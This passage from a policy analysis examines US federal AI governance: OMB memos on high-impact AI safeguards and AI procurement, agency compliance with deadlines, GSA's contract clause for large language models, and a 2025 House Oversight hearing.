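OPM wants to speed up hiring, which takes 87 days on average, according to its *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee*. OPM found that agencies were being "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the clearer instructions but told FedScoop that a tool can have a large effect on an outcome and still not be subject to the safeguards. He called the conclusion about evaluating applicants the "most striking example."

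In the example above, OPM's reasoning works at most for the 20 people whose applications the officer read. The score was the only basis for rejecting the other 880, whose applications nobody read. By OPM's own test, this tool should count as high-impact, but an agency that remembers only the general conclusion could easily miss that. CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* reports that officials also plan to use AI to interview some applicants, which will raise the same question.

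### Two deadlines

The draft gave agencies until August 1, 2024 to put the safeguards in place. Many commenters thought this was too soon, and OMB moved the deadline to December 1. If a use could not feasibly comply by then, the agency could ask OMB before October 15 for one extension of up to a year. A full extension would have ended in December 2025, but by then OMB had replaced the memo and set a new deadline of April 3, 2026.

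FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about the new deadline and published the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Labor Department said it had met every requirement, although it had only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on the safeguards for 90 high-impact uses in operation, and it retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses.

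Other agencies changed their classifications. The Energy Department had listed two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as high-impact, then decided they were not. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Goodloe had worried that two agencies would disagree about one system, but in these cases each agency reversed its own decision. These may have been sensible corrections, but reclassifying a tool also takes much less work than testing it.

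The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories, so the public could not check whether they had safeguards in place. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and identify them by biometric matching. The department had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, though it had known about the deadline for a year.

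Agencies rarely used waivers. The Energy Department had one, which excused a document search tool at Los Alamos from independent review. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so the tool did not need the waiver.

Human review may become harder to provide. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported that Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said cutbacks had left too few resources to keep a person involved in AI tasks. Rojas was talking about AI agents in general, not M-25-21, and he would let them work alone only with minimal privileges and strong risk management. But the safeguard of human oversight and OPM's reason for treating hiring tools as lower-risk both depend on officials having time to examine the AI's work instead of merely approving it.

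### Civil rights and bias under the Act

M-24-10 carried out the Act's duty on bias (duty 3) by requiring comparisons across demographic groups. Some commenters had warned that agencies would struggle to obtain demographic data, and others did not want agencies to collect more of it. OMB therefore focused the final memo on data agencies could readily use.

M-25-21 cites the Act as a reason to protect civil rights and "mitigate any unlawful discrimination." This aim is narrower than duty 3, because a tool can be biased, or affect one group more than another, without breaking the law. Vought carries out another part of the duty by requiring agencies to summarize the data used to develop, train and operate high-impact AI. But M-25-21 gives agencies little guidance on how to find bias.

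## Rules for buying AI, and the committee's turn to faster adoption

Agencies buy much of their AI from companies, so the safeguards depend partly on what the vendors have agreed to. To test a vendor's model or learn what data went into it, an agency needs that right in its contract. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 therefore directed OMB to align AI contracts with the guidance required by the AI in Government Act.

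Young responded with M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), dated September 24, 2024. On April 3, 2025, Vought replaced it with M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025).

### Which contracts M-25-22 covers

M-25-22 applies to all the agencies covered by the Act except the intelligence agencies, and it excludes AI that is part of a national security system. It covers software built mainly for AI and other software with AI built in, but not a "common commercial product" in which AI plays a minor part. A word processor that corrects spelling is therefore exempt, though probably not if an agency buys it mainly for its AI. The memo also excludes AI that a contractor chooses to use while doing other work, but agencies must consider whether to make contractors disclose it.

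The memo applies to contracts agencies advertised on or after September 30, 2025, and to older contracts they extend after that date. Because Vought had rescinded M-24-18 in April, no OMB memo on buying AI governed new contracts for almost six months. In August 2025, during that gap, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, made government-wide agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026).

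M-24-18 applied to ordinary contracts for only 11 days, from March 23, 2025, until Vought rescinded it. GAO says an executive order in January 2025 ended both 2024 memos, but then M-25-22 would not have needed to rescind M-24-18. M-24-18's rules for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI started earlier, and agencies had to bring existing contracts for those uses into line by December 1, 2024. M-25-22 sets no similar deadline for existing contracts, although an agency must still apply M-25-21's safeguards to a high-impact use or stop that use.

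### What the contracts must contain

Contracts must set out what the government owns and what the vendor owns. Agencies should also make sure they can keep using whatever they need to run and monitor the system. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought AI to assess disaster damage from aerial images, but officials told GAO that they could not share the results with state and federal partners because FEMA had not obtained the necessary rights when it awarded the contract.

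M-25-22 directs agencies to permanently prohibit vendors from using non-public agency data or the AI's outputs to train models they offer to others, unless the agency explicitly consents. M-24-18 listed nearly the same rule as a best practice but did not limit it to non-public data.

Contracts must also protect agencies against vendor lock-in, where an agency depends on one supplier because switching would cost too much. A contract might let the agency move data and models elsewhere, give it rights to code written under the contract, or require clear prices and licenses.

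M-25-22 adds a policy of maximizing the use of AI "developed and produced in the United States." It sets no minimum share and does not explain how to classify a model that an American company trained partly abroad.

Before buying a system, an agency must identify the uses it can reasonably foresee and, as far as practicable, decide whether any are likely to be high-impact. It must tell bidders about those uses when practicable, and the contract must ensure that the agency can apply M-25-21's safeguards. The agency must also be able to test the system regularly with its own test data, which the vendor should not be able to see.

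M-25-21's definition of high-impact AI covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision, but a footnote in M-25-22 uses the phrase "the primary basis." That wording is narrower, because a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis. The footnote adopts M-25-21's meaning, so the broader wording should prevail, but a contracting officer who reads only M-25-22 could easily apply the narrower test.

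In several other areas, M-25-22 asks less of vendors than M-24-18 did:

| Subject | M-24-18 | M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious AI incidents | For risky uses, vendors report within 72 hours or another timely period, where practicable | No reporting rule |
| Test results by demographic group | For risky uses, vendors supply them where appropriate | Not mentioned |
| Disclosure of testing | For risky uses, contracts may not stop agencies from disclosing their tests and results | Contracts may not stop agencies from disclosing vendors' tests and results internally |
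| Copyrighted training data | Contracts must address its disclosure | Not mentioned |
| New AI features | Agencies should require notice | Agencies should consider requiring notice |
| Realistic AI-generated media | Vendors of general-purpose generative AI must make it identifiable | Not mentioned |
| Facial recognition and other biometrics | Contracts should address accuracy and lawful data collection | OMB will write a "playbook" |

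The loss of incident reporting is probably the most serious change. Without it, an agency may have to discover a harmful malfunction through its own monitoring. M-25-22 encourages agencies to require vendors to monitor performance and correct unacceptable behavior, but does not encourage them to require reports of what went wrong. The change to disclosure also matters because a vendor can now ask for a contract that keeps test results from the public.

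### What industry had asked for

At the December 2023 hearing, when only the November draft of the rules existed, Goodloe wanted agencies to consider commercial products first, and Nodurft opposed forcing vendors to disclose their training data.

Goodloe largely got the preference for commercial products that she wanted. GAO reports that an executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to buy commercial products and services as far as practicable, and that officials then changed the government's main purchasing rules to match. M-25-22 itself does not rank commercial products above custom ones.

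Buying AI that vendors already offer is faster, but it can make the safeguards harder to apply. FEMA used an existing contract to get an AI tool that helped communities plan for disasters, because awarding a new contract would have made it miss key deadlines. Officials then found that they could not require the vendor to test and improve the tool after the award. In another case, a vendor added an unrequested chatbot to maintenance software that GSA was buying. GAO warned that agencies that accept AI this way, without specific contract terms, risk unexpected costs and declining reliability.

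M-25-22 also favored Nodurft's position. M-24-18 had told agencies to consider requiring details about the source and quality of training data for risky uses, and suggested that they might ask for training logs. M-25-22 calls for "sufficient descriptive information" to complete an impact assessment. OMB had used the same phrase in 2024 to reassure companies that shared Nodurft's concern.

### The memo on "unbiased" AI

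In July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." OMB carried it out through M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued on December 11. It applies to large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, and sets two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
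- **Ideological neutrality:** developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Agencies had to add terms on both principles to new solicitations immediately. They should amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. By March 11, 2026, they also had to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report AI answers that break the principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported on the Defense Department's guidance to its acquisition leaders on October 23, more than seven months after that deadline.

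Vendors must provide at least an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model or its data, user guides, and a way to give feedback. If an agency needs more, it can ask for the results of bias tests or the standing instructions that shape the model's answers. Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise.

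Hickok (2026) criticized the memo in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for subjecting existing contracts to little scrutiny. The first criticism seems right, since an agency can meet the minimum requirement by collecting the vendor's own documents. The second applies mainly to contracts that agencies do not plan to extend.

The memo's idea of bias also differs from the Act's, which concerns discrimination against legally protected groups. M-26-04 applies to any LLM an agency buys, whatever its intended use, while M-25-21's safeguards apply only to high-impact uses. An agency buying a drafting assistant must therefore address the assistant's political neutrality, but need not check whether it works equally well for different groups.

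### GSA's contract clause

M-25-22 and M-26-04 apply to agencies, which then have to write contract terms that bind companies. Officials at all the agencies GAO reviewed said that ready-made terms would help. GSA has now written a standard clause for LLMs, after two drafts that companies disliked.

GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), took its definition of American AI from M-25-22 but went much further. It would have banned AI components made or controlled by non-U.S. entities and let the government use a contractor's system for any lawful purpose, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). In June, GSA replaced the ban with a preference for models from companies incorporated in the United States and narrowed the government's license to use contractors' systems. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia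 still objected, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). Their complaints included the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the language on "unbiased AI principles."

GSA issued the final clause in late September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that it can apply before going through formal rulemaking. It took effect on October 19, 2026. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) and Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describe its main terms:

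- It applies when an agency buys a product in which an LLM is an important feature and the LLM handles government data. It does not normally apply to a contractor's internal tools.
- It overrides conflicting commercial terms of service.
- The contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. It has seven days to report a material change that makes the model more biased, less safe or less truthful.
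- The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model's factual answers accurate and objective.
- The government can test the model for bias, safety and "unsolicited ideological content," among other things, and suspend its use at any time.

The 72-hour deadline resembles the one in M-24-18, but the older rule applied to serious malfunctions whether or not the vendor had broken the contract. The clause no longer explicitly bans embedding partisan judgments. M-26-04 still requires contracts to address ideological neutrality, so agencies may need to add their own terms.

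Companies were relieved by the final text of the GSA's AI acquisitions clause but still worried about how it would work, according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. The clause also leaves a large gap for agencies, which still have to write their own terms for the many high-impact systems, such as facial recognition, that do not use LLMs.

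### What agencies record about their purchases

M-25-22 required GSA to build an online repository by October 20, 2025, where agencies could share contract language, prices and other lessons from buying AI. Only the executive branch can use it, whereas M-24-18 had encouraged agencies to publish such material where possible so that vendors could see it too.

GAO examined 13 AI purchases at GSA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA). None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it learned, and officials said their policies did not require them to. In January 2023, for example, VA gave up on a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, after concluding that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. The officials responsible did not document the lessons, although VA was buying other AI for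 suicide prevention.

FEMA did not record that its damage-assessment model had trouble distinguishing types of homes, and it kept the vendor for another year. The agency had retired the system by February 2026.

GAO's 13 cases do not represent all federal purchases, and GAO reviewed the policies in effect in September 2025, three months before M-25-22 required agencies to update them. The memo also says only that agencies "should" contribute to the repository, so GAO found that the agencies were unprepared, not that they had broken a rule. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to require such records, and GAO lists the recommendations as open.

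### The June 2025 hearing

The full Oversight Committee held a hearing called "The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" on June 5, 2025, before the main deadlines in M-25-21 and M-25-22.

Mace complained in her prepared remarks that a "cumbersome procurement process" kept agencies from some of the best new technology (House Oversight Committee, *Mace Opens Hearing Examining the Federal Government’s Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). When the White House announced the memos, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, had also blamed slow adoption largely on bureaucracy and outdated purchasing. Mace welcomed the administration's instructions to prioritize AI and improve procurement, clearly referring to the two memos, though she did not name them.

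She contrasted this with Biden's "heavy-handed, regulation-first approach" and said that her subcommittee had held hearings on its "disastrous impacts." But the subcommittee's three hearings on the guidance took place before OMB finished M-24-10, so they could not have shown the memo's effects. Mace also entered into the record a statement from the committee's chairman, James Comer of Kentucky, on the committee's role in ensuring that agencies use AI responsibly. She praised the Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act, a bill that Comer led with the Democrat Jamie Raskin in the previous Congress.

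Thierer, who had criticized Biden's executive order in March 2024, quoted M-25-21 with approval. He wanted agencies to move faster and cited an estimate that AI could bring the government productivity gains of up to $532 billion a year by 2028. The estimate came from Accenture, a consulting firm that sells technology services to the government.

The other witnesses who pressed for adoption talked mostly about AI in general:

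- Linda Miller, founder of the fraud-prevention company TrackLight, said that AI could find fraud that people would miss. She advised agencies to buy commercial tools because code they write themselves would soon be obsolete.
- Bhavin Shah, chief executive of Moveworks, which makes AI assistants for employees, said that the government was losing out by adopting AI too slowly.
- Yll Bajraktari, president of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, spoke about competition with China and the energy that AI needs.

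Their testimony supports the aims of the 2025 memos but offers little evidence about the rules themselves. Miller and Shah also had a commercial interest in faster adoption.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert invited by the Democrats, warned that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was taking data out of agencies and feeding it into AI systems. Democratic members shared his concern. The House Oversight Committee's press summary, *Congress Must Ensure the Federal Government Has Tools to Deploy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), quotes the four other witnesses but leaves out Schneier and every Democrat.

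### Did the safeguards cover what Schneier described?

For the most part, they did not. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply M-25-21's safeguards, and M-25-22's contract rules did not begin until the end of September 2025. M-24-10's safeguards were already due when DOGE started work in January 2025, and OMB did not replace that memo until April 2025. But those safeguards applied only to AI that affected people's rights or safety in the ways the memo defined.

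The larger problem is that both sets of safeguards depend on how an agency uses an AI system's output. Copying a database or combining it with another agency's produces no AI output. If officials had then used AI to decide whose benefits to stop, that use could have been high-impact, but the safeguards would still have covered only the decision, not how the data was obtained.

M-25-22's limit on training comes closer to Schneier's concern. If DOGE put agency data into a commercial model under a new contract, the vendor should not be able to train its public models on that data. But the limit does not stop government employees from moving the data, and an agency can consent to the training. Federal privacy and information security laws are more relevant to the conduct Schneier described than either memo.

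The committee held a roundtable in April 2026. GAO published its review of AI purchasing the same month, at the request of Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis rather than the committee. When Democrats take over the House majority in January 2027, they will control the committee's hearings and can decide whether to return to DOGE's use of data.

### Acquisition and barriers under the Act

The Act required OMB to guide agencies' policies on buying AI (duty 1), and M-25-22 does so in detail. The memo required agencies to revise their purchasing procedures where necessary by December 29, 2025, and to decide how they would handle data rights, testing and vendor lock-in.

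Duty 2 is to remove barriers to AI while protecting rights and security. Officials told GAO that the barriers included a shortage of technical experts, unclear prices and slow contracting. Senior VA officials said awarding a contract could take two years. M-25-22 addresses these barriers with teams of specialists, purchasing guides and the shared repository, but it sets no time limit for awarding a contract, and the demonstrations and tests it calls for could add to the work.

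M-25-22 tells agencies to consider and mitigate risks to privacy, civil liberties and civil rights throughout a purchase. But it no longer calls for vendors to provide incident reports or test results by demographic group, which would help agencies find out whether those risks had led to harm.
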